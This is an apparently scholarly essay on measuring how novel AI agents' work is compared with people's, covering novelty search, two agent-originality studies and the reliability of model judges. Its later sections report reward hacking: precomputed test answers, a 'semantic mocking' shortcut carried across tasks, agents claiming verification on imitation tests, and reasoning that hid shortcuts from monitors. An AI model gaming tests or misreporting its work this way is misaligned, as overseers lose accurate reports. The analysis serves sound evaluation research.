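Experiments with simulated robots show what happens when researchers change only the description of behaviour. In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer generates many candidate controllers for a robot, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats. The score usually measures progress towards a goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) presents novelty search, the method for which Meyerson and colleagues learned their behaviour descriptions. Novelty search ignores progress towards the goal and rewards controllers only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

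They developed it because progress can be misleading. To escape from a finger trap, a person has to push their fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse.

A list of numbers usually describes each behaviour, so the search can measure its distance from the behaviours of the current population and from an archive of earlier ones. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, give a simple version of the reward, the sparseness of the region around a behaviour $x$:

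$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behaviour to $x$, and the experimenter chooses $k$. The sparseness is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, so it is high where few earlier robots have been. If the sparseness exceeds a threshold, the behaviour joins the archive.

Suppose the description is the robot's final position in the maze and $k=3$. One robot stops in a popular dead end, where its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 4 centimetres away, so its sparseness is 2. Another stops in an unexplored corridor, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, and scores 40. A third tours the whole maze before stopping at the same spot as the first, and it also scores 2 because the description leaves out the journey. If the description were the robot's path, the tour could be the most novel behaviour.

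Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced robots that reached the end of the maze after significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded progress. In a second task, its two-legged robots walked significantly further. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is feasible because many controllers produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers. In terms of abstraction maps, novelty search works because its description of behaviour is coarse. The maze result also held when they added dimensions to the description.

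Added detail did cause trouble in Gomes and colleagues' study of simulated robot swarms. In one task, the robots had to share a charging station so that each had regular, exclusive access to it. The descriptions covered the swarm as a whole and did not depend on the number of robots. A simple summary of an entire simulation was enough for novelty search to find good solutions. Some other descriptions made the space of behaviours too large and the search less effective, because it can then explore variety unrelated to the task.

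The difference from the maze result suggests that the effect of extra detail probably depends on whether the added features are related to success. Gomes and colleagues also warn that a description with too little detail merges notably different behaviours, so the search may discard a new behaviour because it looks the same as an old one. They reduced the problem of excessive variety by combining novelty with a measure of performance. In one version, the search can explore any new behaviour as long as its solutions meet a gradually rising performance standard.

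*Quality Diversity* (2016) examines a harder case, in which the researcher wants one kind of variety but the search requires another. It studies algorithms that look for the best performer in every region of a space of behaviours. In a maze, describing behaviour by final position works well because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. But a researcher may want simulated creatures that walk well on two, four and six legs, and trying new numbers of legs doesn't by itself lead to better walking.

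Researchers usually guided the search by the same description in which they wanted variety. In difficult mazes, this could prevent the search from finding the best solutions. The paper's remedy, guiding the search by several descriptions at once, overcame some of these failures.

The robot experiments support using several descriptions, but they had an independent test, which was whether the robot left the maze. Comparisons between agents and people have no such test of whether a description is good. The experiments still suggest a practical way to combine descriptions. An analyst could use detailed action logs to find unusual runs, then describe where the figures in those runs came from to show what was unusual about them. Descriptions learned from successful runs could be used alongside these as another level.

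### Reporting a profile

The resulting proposal is to report difference and novelty at several named levels, with a human-human baseline at each. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues reported similarity this way. Wang and colleagues gave no such baseline for the drop in agreement one level down.

The receipts task shows what a profile adds. The table compares the two agents from the earlier calculations. The mixed agent divides its runs among the three script routes, and the hasty agent always uses the unchecked script. Each figure is the agent's novel share minus the share we would expect from another person, given the ten people in the earlier example.

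| Description | Mixed agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | 0 | 0 |
| Route | 0.7 | 1 |
| Tool | 0 | 0 |
| Source of figures | 0.3 | 0 |
| One-line plan | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two agents have the same average, but one makes up figures in three runs out of ten and the other never does. Only the row for the source of figures shows this difference. The hasty agent is more novel by route because it never checks its work. Averaging across levels therefore brings back the problem the profile was meant to solve, because someone must decide how much each level counts. InnoGym's average over six dimensions has the same weakness.

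The rows also help show where an agent and people differ. If the agent uses different tools but takes its figures from the same source, the scaffold is a likely explanation. If the figures come from a different source, an auditor should read the script.

### Picking the level that suits the claim

A profile gives its author several results to choose from. A company can emphasize the result for the one-line plan to call its agent humanlike, or the result for the route to call it original. Both statements would be true, and the full table might be in an appendix that few people read.

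An author can sort five routes into groups in 52 ways, from all separate to all together. For the mixed agent, 22 of these groupings give a novel share of 0, ten give 0.3, ten give 0.4 and ten give 0.7. Many of the groupings would be absurd, such as one that pairs careful typing with invented figures alone, but an author needs only one that sounds reasonable.

Testing at several levels also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agent behaved exactly as people do, a test at the usual 5 percent threshold would report a difference one time in twenty. With independent tests at five levels, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23 percent. Levels that describe the same trajectories are rarely independent, so the true chance will usually be lower, but it will exceed 5 percent unless the tests nearly always agree.

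Defenders of the profile can reply that researchers should fix the levels before they see the data, by writing down each abstraction map, the measure, the baseline and the level on which the main claim will rest. Goodman's remark that the theory under test determines what counts as repeating an experiment suggests how to choose that level. A study of whether agents fabricate data should base its main claim on where the figures came from, while a study of whether agents can share a workspace with people might base it on which tools they use.

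This reply is largely convincing. Researchers who report only one level face the same problem, because they have also chosen a level and readers can't see what the others would have shown. With a profile and a plan written in advance, readers can at least notice when the headline result comes from a different level than the one the researchers named.

Levels fixed in advance can still be uninformative. Because coarser maps can only lower the novel share, someone could deliberately commit to five coarse ones and report a reassuring zero for each. The human-human baseline wouldn't expose this, because people would score 0 as well. Researchers could expose it by planting a few runs they know to be different, such as a script with made-up figures, and checking which levels separate them from honest work. A level that doesn't separate them can't support a claim that the agent was honest.

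The plan can also be too rigid. Researchers may think of the most important level only after they see an agent invent figures, because nobody who had watched only careful clerks would have thought to record where the figures came from. They should be free to add that level, provided they report when they added it and then apply it unchanged to new recordings. Shu and colleagues tested their fixed rules on a second set of tasks in much the same way.

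## Whether agents are more original than people: two studies with different answers

Two studies published in August 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI agents find new ways of working. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang report that an agent running GPT-5 produced more novel solutions than people who had won gold medals for the same tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues examined 252 solutions from seven newer models and accepted only three as novel. Both studies compare solution ideas and try to ignore wording, but they judge novelty against different baselines.

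### Agents against thousands of notebooks

Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions, and many entrants publish their code there as notebooks. Bhushan and colleagues chose ten past competitions, with tasks such as recognising diseased cassava leaves and grading essays. Each has between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks with valid scores. This reference set is far larger than InnoGym's and also includes weaker attempts.

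They compare solutions by episode. An episode begins when the agent proposes a plan and ends when its code runs and gets a valid score, so an attempt that crashes twice before it works counts once. GPT-5 and the smaller model Qwen3-32B ran in the scaffold AIDE, which keeps building on its best solution so far. Qwen3-32B also ran in a second scaffold, AIRA-Dojo. Each combination of model and scaffold was run on every task eight times, with up to eight hours and ten episodes per run.

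Comparing every episode with thousands of notebooks would cost too much, so the method narrows the search first. A language model summarises each solution, human or agent, in at most 200 words, and an embedding model retrieves the human solutions with the most similar summaries. GPT-5 then compares the agent's solution with these on six dimensions: the way it divides up the problem, the core algorithm, the representation of the data, the training strategy, the structure of the pipeline and the use of knowledge about the task. A dimension counts as different only if the agent departs from every retrieved human solution on it. The scores are:

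- 0 if no dimension differs;
- 1 if one dimension differs in a minor way;
- 2 if one major dimension differs (the algorithm, the data representation or the division of the problem);
- 3 if two or three major dimensions differ;
- 4 if at least four dimensions differ, including the algorithm and the division of the problem.

| Solutions | Average novelty (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| People, bronze medal | 0.29 |
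| People, silver medal | 0.52 |
| People, gold medal | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIRA-Dojo | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different task | 2.39 |

GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as the gold medallists, while Qwen3-32B did not differ significantly from them. GPT-5 was ahead on all ten tasks except predicting the pressure in a medical ventilator, where it averaged 0.97 and the gold medallists averaged 1.86. Giving every task equal weight lowers the gold medallists' average to 0.57 and leaves GPT-5's at 1.42, so GPT-5's lead doesn't depend on a few tasks with many gold-medal notebooks.

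As a check, shown in the last row of the table, Bhushan and colleagues scored solutions that agents had written for one competition against the human notebooks for another, which used a different kind of data. GPT-5's real attempts scored well below these mismatched solutions, and the researchers take this as evidence that GPT-5 was not just being different at random. That seems fair, but the mismatched solutions also had the highest average novelty in the table, even though they solve the wrong problem.

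They therefore treat novelty as only one part of creativity and assess separately whether a solution is useful. Only 17 of GPT-5's 80 runs (21.25 percent) reached medal level. In one run on the cassava leaves, GPT-5 began conventionally and reached a novelty of 4 by its fourth episode. It then kept refining that method, but its accuracy did not change for six episodes.

The human scores don't measure how original people can be, because the medal-winning notebooks date from after each competition had closed, when their authors could read everyone else's published work and had good reason to reuse whatever worked. These notebooks were also selected for good results, while the agents' episodes were included whatever their score. It would be fairer to compare medal-level agent solutions with medal-level human ones, or all the ag 'solutions with all the human ones. The design does favour people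 in one way, since each human notebook is compared only with earlier notebooks, while the agents' solutions are compared with the whole collection.

### What the human labels tested

Bhushan and colleagues also checked several automatic measures of novelty against human judgement. Three annotators labelled 300 agent episodes from 0 to 4. Their agreement was 0.724 by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 came closest to their majority labels, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The best embedding measure, the distance to the nearest earlier episode, reached 0.637. The fraction of an episode's concepts that had not appeared before, which is the idea behind NeoCoder's formula, reached 0.508.

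For these labels, the annotators judged whether an episode differed from the same agent's earlier episodes. This is a different question from the one in the comparison with people, and it requires less knowledge of the field to answer, so the labels do not directly support that comparison. In the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's terms, the 300 labels concern psychological creativity, where an idea is new to whoever has it, while the score of 1.42 concerns historical creativity, where nobody has had the idea before.

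The two scales also have different rules for recombination. An episode that recombines parts the agent has already used gets a 1 on the annotators' scale, while a solution that recombines parts from the retrieved human notebooks can get a 0 on the other. The correlation of 0.732 is good evidence that GPT-5 can recognise a change of method, but nobody has checked its scores against human experts' scores on the scale where the agent ranks above the gold medallists.

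### Sorting solutions into categories

Li and colleagues gave seven models 36 tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0, all run in the Claude Code scaffold. In each task, the agent has to improve a program that works but is slow or weak. The tasks range from fine-tuning a model on visual mathematics problems to sorting numbers faster. Each model tried each task three times, and Li and colleagues analysed the best of the three solutions.

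A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the code changes, the history of saved versions and the agent's journal, then put each solution in one of eight categories.

| Category | What the solution does |
|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | changes only numbers, such as a learning rate |
| Training signal or data | changes what a model learns from or how training rewards it |
| Structural swap | replaces a naive implementation with a textbook algorithm |
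| Stacked composition | combines two or more known improvements |
| Search and hard-code | searches for an answer, then writes it into the program |
| Evaluation hacking | exploits the test to avoid the intended computation |
| Novel approach | uses an idea clearly outside the task's standard repertoire |
| Other | is incomplete, crashes or fits nowhere else |

Stacked composition was the largest category for every model and made up 111 of the 252 solutions (44.0 percent). Another 16 (6.3 percent) were classed as evaluation hacking, which here means taking an evaluation shortcut, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of them. Li and colleagues reviewed every candidate for the novel category by hand and kept three (1.2 percent of all solutions).

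Those three solutions came from GLM, Kimi and LongCat, not from the two highest-scoring models. Kimi's solution predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image was moving and then correcting the result. LongCat had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible, and it found a small set of bits that acts as a chokepoint in the network. GLM built a circuit that compares numbers without spare bits. Li and colleagues count all three as novel because they use familiar components in ways that the standard approaches would not suggest, although none of them introduced a new basic technique.

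The procedure was more likely to miss novel solutions than to accept false ones. The judge had instructions to choose a conventional category when in doubt, and the manual review could remove solutions from the novel category but not add any. The instructions also gave an example of a novel idea, which was to turn a bit-flipping attack into a search for the one weight whose loss would collapse the network. LongCat did something very similar, so the judge may have found that kind of novelty easier to recognise than others. Even if the solutions were independent, finding only three novel ones would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.4 percent.

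The study has no human baseline, so 1.2 percent could be low, normal or high for an engineer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide some evidence on this. They gave language models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran the experiments each proposed. They sorted 540 model submissions and all the final human submissions into four classes. Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, composed ones combine published components, modified ones change the structure of a component, and invented ones contain a component with no precedent.

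Of the human submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. None of the human or model submissions was invented. The human sample is so small that experts could invent something in up to about 12 percent of attempts without it showing up here. But invention was rare among people as well as agents, and good results didn't require it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' scores with less than half the computing time.

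### Why the answers differ

The two August results are compatible because one is relative and the other is absolute. Bhushan and colleagues claim that GPT-5 scores higher than certain people, while Li and colleagues claim that few solutions pass a high bar. An average of 1.42 could come from 58 solutions that score 1 and 42 that score 2, and perhaps none of them would count as a novel approach.

The studies probably reach different answers mainly because they use different reference sets. Bhushan and colleagues count a method as new if it differs from the notebooks that entrants published. Li and colleagues count it as new only if a competent practitioner would not recognise it as a known technique. A textbook algorithm that no Kaggle entrant used is therefore new by the first standard but not by the second. Entrants may well have ignored such an algorithm because it works badly, which would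 also help explain why GPT-5's methods were so novel but won so few medals.

The same effect appears in legal drafting. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) compares the clauses of 40 constitutions written by AI agents with two bodies of human law. Some clauses were far from anything in human constitutions but close to existing rules on digital rights, so whether they count as original depends on which body of law they are compared with.

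The unit of comparison may also help explain the different answers. Bhushan and colleagues average over every episode that produced a valid score, including experiments that led nowhere, while Li and colleagues keep only the best of three runs. If unusual methods tend to perform badly, keeping only the best run removes most of them. *When AI Designs AI* offers some evidence that unusual methods do perform badly. Of the agent solutions it examined, 23 fell outside the range of designs people had used, and none of the 23 was in the top quarter for its task.

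Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because the newer models would have to be less original than GPT-5. TasteVal shows the opposite trend, with modified submissions rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the later models. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation, because programmers have been speeding up sorting for decades and an agent has little chance of finding a nonstandard method.

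Both studies also fix the goal in advance, so they can't detect an agent that asks a new question. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) looks at research ideas, where agents can ask new questions, and finds that they rarely do. The ideas differ from earlier work mostly in their methods, which are often modifications or recombinations of known ones.

### Whether a new combination is new

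Most solutions in these studies combine existing parts, so the results depend heavily on how each scheme treats combinations. On Bhushan and colleagues' scale, an agent that takes its algorithm from one retrieved notebook and its data representation from another gets no credit for either. InnoGym measures the distance to the nearest whole solution, so it would give the same mixture a positive score. Li and colleagues never count stacking techniques as novel, even a dozen of them, but they do accept a solution built from familiar parts if it recasts the problem.

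*When AI Designs AI* shows how much the level of comparison can matter within a single set of solutions. It divides the methods for each of six tasks into modules and records which option a method uses in each module. The options come from 327 human reference entries. Of the agents' methods, 45.3 percent match a human method in every module, and the other 54.7 percent have no exact human precedent. Only 3.2 percent could not be described with the modules found in human methods, and in the rest, 95.3 percent of the individual choices had already appeared in a human method. More than half of the agents' methods are therefore new when compared as wholes, but nearly all of them are made from parts found in human methods.

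A good argument against counting every new combination as original is that an agent choosing its options at random would nearly always look original. For example, a task with six modules and five options for each has 15,625 possible methods, and even 80 different human methods would cover only about half a percent of them.

Refusing to count any combination of familiar components as original is not much better. That would rule out 72 percent of the experts' submissions in TasteVal, however clever they were, and the three solutions that Li and colleagues accepted, which also combine familiar components.

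A sensible compromise is to grade combinations by how obvious they are. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* does this on a 100-point scale. Combinations that a practitioner would predictably try get 21 to 40, ones that most researchers would not think to try get 61 to 80, and only a new training mechanism gets more than 80. This requires judging what is obvious, but that judgement can be partly tested, because a combination that several people arrive at separately was probably obvious.

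### Scoring one set of solutions under both schemes

The simplest way to find out why the studies disagree is to score the same solutions with both schemes. The Kaggle tasks are better for this because they already have human solutions. A researcher could take agent episodes and human notebooks of all quality levels, remove any sign of who wrote them, and give each a score from 0 to 4 and one of the eight categories.

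The published instructions already suggest where the schemes would disagree. The table applies them to four imagined solutions.

| Solution | Score from 0 to 4 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques, each found in a retrieved notebook | 0 | stacked composition |
| A textbook algorithm that no retrieved notebook uses | 2 | structural swap |
| Familiar parts that recast the problem in an unpublished way | 2 or more | novel approach |
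| Answers recovered from the test and looked up | up to 4 | evaluation hacking |

If GPT-5's episodes kept their average of 1.42 but hardly any counted as novel approaches, the choice of scheme would explain most of the disagreement. If a tenth of them counted as novel, the disagreement would have to come from the tasks, the models or the selection of the best runs. Repeating the analysis with only the best of every three runs would isolate the effect of selection. Replacing the retrieved notebooks with a search of the published literature, as Jaffe and Sherburn used to classify submissions, would isolate the effect of the reference set.

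The test would also measure how often people produce novel approaches by the standard of Li and colleagues, which nobody has done. It would need roughly 770 independent solutions each from people and agents to distinguish reliably between a rate of 1 percent for people and 3 percent for agents. TasteVal comes closest so far because it classifies agents and people the same way, but it uses only one scheme and 24 experts.

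### A shortcut under each scheme

The last row of that table matters most for safety. It is an evaluation shortcut, which many researchers call reward hacking. One task Li and colleagues used was to compute the edit distance between a million pairs of strings as fast as possible. In one run, Claude worked out how the test generated its random strings. During the warm-up, before timing began, its program recreated all the pairs and computed the answers. It then looked them up during the timed run and received full marks.

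Li and colleagues classify this as evaluation hacking, which never counts as novel under their instructions, however clever it is. The scale from 0 to 4 has no such rule. A program that predicts the test's random numbers could easily score 3 or 4, because it divides up the problem differently from ordinary solutions, uses a different core mechanism and exploits different knowledge.

Adding usefulness would make the problem worse. Bhushan and colleagues define a creative solution as both novel and useful, and they measure usefulness by the task score. A successful shortcut scores well on both. If a Kaggle entrant had already published the shortcut, its novelty would drop to 0, but the measure still wouldn't identify it as a cheat. If the 200-word summary left the shortcut out, the program might be judged conventional.

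Anyone who uses novelty as a warning sign or a goal needs to separate novel approaches from shortcuts. Li and colleagues found 3 novel approaches and 16 exploitative shortcuts, which together make up 7.5 percent of all solutions. A measure that merged the two would show a modest amount of originality, most of it exploits. It would credit GPT-5.5 with eight original solutions in 36 tasks, although the model found no novel approaches. A developer who rewarded all 19 solutions during training would mostly be rewarding exploits, and one who penalised them all would also discourage the three novel approaches. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) warns that training on tests with exploitable weaknesses can reinforce bad behaviour, which can then spread to other kinds of misconduct.

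The ratio of 16 to 3 is not a reliable general rate. Shortcuts often earn high scores, so keeping the best of three runs favours them, and only the novel solutions had to pass a manual review. How often agents take shortcuts also depends on how well the designers have protected the test against cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn, who took care to make cheating difficult, found no violations in the official submissions of four recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Neither of the August studies reports how often people take shortcuts on the same tasks, so there is no human-human baseline for shortcuts.

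A shortcut can also pass from one task to another under a harmless name. Li and colleagues had the models write down lessons from one task and use them on the next. Gemini recorded a technique it called "semantic mocking". When a later task was to speed up a standard cryptographic function, it computed the result during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the function was no faster. Someone who read only the lesson might have mistaken it for a new engineering idea.

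The eight categories have their own weaknesses. Each solution gets a single label, so a program with both a new algorithm and a stored answer must go under one or the other. Writing a precomputed answer into a program is legitimate when the task is to find that answer, as it was for the bit flips, but a cheat when the task is to compute it quickly. The code may look similar in both cases, so the judge has to know the purpose of the task. The categories also don't distinguish familiar exploits from new ones, which matters because testers can block the exploits they know about but are more likely to miss new ones.

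It is safer to ask separately whether a method has a precedent and whether it does the task as intended. Jaffe and Sherburn nearly do this. Before they classify anything, an auditing model reads the full record of each run and flags submissions that broke the rules, and the researchers confirm these by hand and discard them. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. A submission that does this can still use an ordinary method, so a check for novelty alone could miss it.

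Checking whether an agent tampered with the scoring program is not enough either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that shortcuts can also lie in the data an agent is asked to model, where a statistical accident gives away the answers. Planting such shortcuts can test whether an auditor or a scoring scheme catches them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* builds shortcuts into tasks so that a simple program can record whether an agent used one. Solutions that use these shortcuts could also go into the joint test, and any scheme that rated them highly original would be unsuitable for judging risk.

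## Whether labels written by a language model can be trusted

Fixed rules have many faults, but they always give the same log the same labels. Comparisons of workflow steps and solution ideas may not be as consistent, because both usually rely on a judge model to write the descriptions or decide which ones match. Their results depend on whether the judge makes the same distinctions as informed people would, and whether it makes the same ones when run again.

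The earlier studies give some reason to trust these labels. The judge that checked workflow steps agreed fairly well with people, and InnoGym's judge ranked a handful of methods much as students did. However, the Kaggle study tested its judge on an easier question than the one the judge was later used to answer.

### Measures that follow the wording

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the NeoCoder team) tested four automatic measures of creativity. The team collected more and less creative examples of three kinds of text: film plots by people and by language models, unconventional and conventional ways of solving a problem with everyday objects, and introductions to accepted and rejected research papers.

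The Creativity Index is based on how much of a text consists of word sequences not found in a large collection of web text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The template measure is based on common sequences of parts of speech, so a lower figure means more original sentences. The last measure is a score that a judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave using a rubric.

| Texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common template (%) | Judge's score |
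|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots by people | 0.72 | 7.03 | 77.3 | 2.69 |
| Film plots by models | 0.53 | 7.36 | 96.7 | 2.02 |
| Unconventional solutions | 0.76 | 13.98 | 38.7 | 3.02 |
| Conventional solutions | 0.75 | 14.11 | 31.9 | 2.60 |
| Accepted papers | 0.71 | 8.62 | 54.6 | 2.84 |
| Rejected papers | 0.71 | 8.50 | 63.2 | 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separates more creative from less creative texts only for the film plots. All the less creative plots came from language models, so the index may be detecting machine prose rather than dull ideas. The template measure rates the less creative solutions as more creative, and perplexity barely separates the two groups for any kind of text. The judge did best, with a clear difference for two of the three kinds of text.

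The index also depends on run length. With runs of five words, human plots scored 0.22 higher on one reference collection. The gap shrank to 0.09 when the index was averaged over runs of five to eleven words, because most long runs are new no matter who wrote them.

Lu and colleagues then scored three versions of the same film plots, taken from different websites. A measure of ideas should give all three the same score. The share of texts with a common template ranged from 5 to 85 percent, while the judge's average ranged only from 2.65 to 2.85, a difference of about a quarter of the standard deviation of its scores. They count this as an inconsistency too, which seems harsh. Wording affected the judge's scores much less than it affected the template measure, which is one reason to use a judge to compare solution ideas.

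Reducing texts to their concepts did not by itself separate unconventional solutions from conventional ones. In a further test, a model extracted five core concepts from each text, and the score was the average embedding distance between them. Both kinds of solution scored 0.402. But this score measures how varied the concepts in one text are, not how far they are from earlier work, so the result is weak evidence about methods that compare a solution with known ones.

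### The same judge, asked again

The judge was much less consistent when the question changed. Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was conventional, then whether it was unconventional, and about 20 percent of the verdicts contradicted each other. They also gave the judge 20 problem-solving cases three times each. Its answers were consistent on 40 percent of the cases, and both consistent and correct on only about 15 percent. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give three matching answers 25 percent of the time and three correct ones 12.5 percent of the time. This is a poor result, though 20 cases is a small sample.

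Other parts of a conversation can also change a score. In one exchange, Claude lowered its overall rating of a paper from 7 to 6 after considering that the conference accepted only 30 percent of submissions. Lu and colleagues present this as useful self-correction. The same effect is a risk when comparing trajectories, because two runs could get different labels depending on what else the prompt mentioned.

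On research papers, the judge's scores for contribution correlated at only 0.159 with those of human reviewers, and the highest correlation for any judge was 0.234. The study's design may explain some of this weakness. The judges read only introductions, and the sample matched papers on soundness and presentation, which probably narrowed the differences that reviewers agree about. The study does not report the correlation between reviewers, so it is hard to know how high a correlation a judge could have reached.

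These judges are old, and creativity is harder to label than reading a file, so the exact rates shouldn't be carried over to current models. But anyone who uses a current model as a judge needs to measure the same things.

### Models that agree with one another

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* reports better results with newer judges and plainer labels. Its taxonomy has 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval and evaluation, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. A judge model picks out passages in an agent's written thoughts and actions, then labels each one at all three levels and attaches the quotation.

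Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each labelled 25 runs from each of three agents. The rankings of the ten actions by frequency correlated at 0.88 to 0.99 between models.

Rankings can agree almost perfectly when the labels don't. Suppose two judges each label 100 steps, calling 50 of them reasoning, 30 executing and 20 evaluating, but choose the steps at random. Their rankings are identical. On individual steps, they would agree about 38 times, which is exactly what chance predicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

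$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Here both are 0.38, so kappa is 0.

The paper also compares the labels passage by passage, which is a much better test.

| Kappa between | Actions | Sub-actions | Finest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, runs by a Claude model | 0.69–0.85 | 0.64–0.80 | 0.59–0.76 |
| Two models, runs by GPT-4o | 0.82–0.86 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.66–0.71 |
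| A person and a model (36 quotations) | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Two people (90 quotations) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

For the ten broad actions, models agree with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. For the finest categories, models agree with each other about twice as well as they agree with people. Models may apply the 120 definitions more carefully than people can, or they may share a reading of the definitions that people don't. Their agreement with one another is consistent with either explanation.

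Agreement between judges is good evidence of accuracy only if their mistakes are independent. If two judges err independently and each answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree on 82 percent. But language models learn from much of the same text, and these three followed the same written definitions, so they may make the same mistakes. In the receipts task, all three might wrongly label the script that contains invented figures as "extract figures from receipts".

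The models' figures also leave out some disagreement. Those in the first row of the table cover only the 523 passages that all three models picked out, so they exclude any passage that one model labelled and another ignored. Yet Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that most of their model's errors concerned how to group actions in the first place.

People don't automatically agree on the boundaries between labels either. Two of the researchers practised on sentences from research papers and reached a kappa of only 0.53 for actions. They then spent about an hour and a half discussing unclear definitions and wrote explicit rules for the boundaries. On 20 new sentences, their kappa was 0.87. They agreed largely because they had settled these boundaries, and a judge model needs the same written rules.

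### What agents write about their own work

A language model judge can be consistent, agree with people and still be wrong if it relies on an agent's own account. That account does sometimes reveal what the actions don't. In one run described in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, an agent repairing Django, a Python web framework, wrote that testing its changes would be prudent, but that it couldn't run a server and would submit them anyway. The commands alone would show that a test was missing, but not that the agent knew it needed one. The judge found this pattern in 4 of 16 sampled failures and 1 of 16 sampled successes, but it would not have labeled an agent that skipped the test without comment.

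Agents' accounts of their work can also make weak evidence sound strong. In another Django repair, the agents couldn't run the project's tests, so they wrote a small imitation of the relevant code and reported that a test on the imitation passed. The label "Verified the fix" would summarise their report fairly well, even though the fix was never run against the project's tests.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a judge that read a model's written reasoning was much better at catching shortcuts than one that saw only actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning but warn that its usefulness may be fragile.

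A training accident at Google shows how easily a model's written reasoning can become unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

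Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them out of its reasoning. If the 26 percent rise means it took 126 at the end, it mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61 percent figure counts words associated with shortcuts, so the model may mostly have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. An analyst who labelled runs by those words would have reported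 a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

People can also be misled by an agent's account of its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes an automatic grader that flagged some solutions by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the flags were errors. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, so the grader was right. Agreement between a model's labels and people's judgments is therefore little evidence that the labels are correct if the people have read only the agent's account.

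Future models may also produce less visible reasoning to read. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models did.

Labels should be based on actions and their effects rather than on an agent's written reasoning. This makes comparisons with people fairer, because recordings of office workers contain no written reasoning. An agent's reasoning is still useful for deciding where to look. For example, if an agent writes that it made up some figures, that is a good reason to check the script that produced them. But an agent's claim that the figures came from receipts doesn't justify skipping that check.

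Labels that record an action's effect also need interpretation. TraceProbe can establish that an edit survived to the end of a run, but Shu and colleagues point out that such labels don't show whether the action was correct. If the edit was to a script containing figures, someone still has to trace where the figures came from. A judge model can do this if it has the files, and a person can then check its answer against the files.

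### Checks for a careful study

The language model should label each record without information about whether a person or an AI agent did the work. Removing names isn't enough, because a record of a thousand clicks obviously came from a person and a long script probably didn't. Researchers could first reduce both kinds of record to file changes and their sources, then have the model classify each one as human or agent. If its accuracy is much better than chance, the labelling isn't blind.

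Blind labelling matters especially for novelty, because novel solutions are rare. Suppose 3 percent of an agent's solutions are novel, and the judge finds all of them but also labels 5 percent of the familiar ones novel. Then about 62 percent of the solutions it labels novel are familiar. Subtracting a human baseline removes these errors only if the judge mislabels people's familiar solutions equally often.

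Each question should go to the judge several times, in different wordings and with the solutions in a different order. "Do these use the same method?" and "Do these use different methods?" should get opposite answers. A majority vote reduces random errors, but slowly. If votes are independent and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with three votes and 73 percent with nine. Voting doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. In the test by Lu and colleagues, more than half of the consistent answers were wrong.

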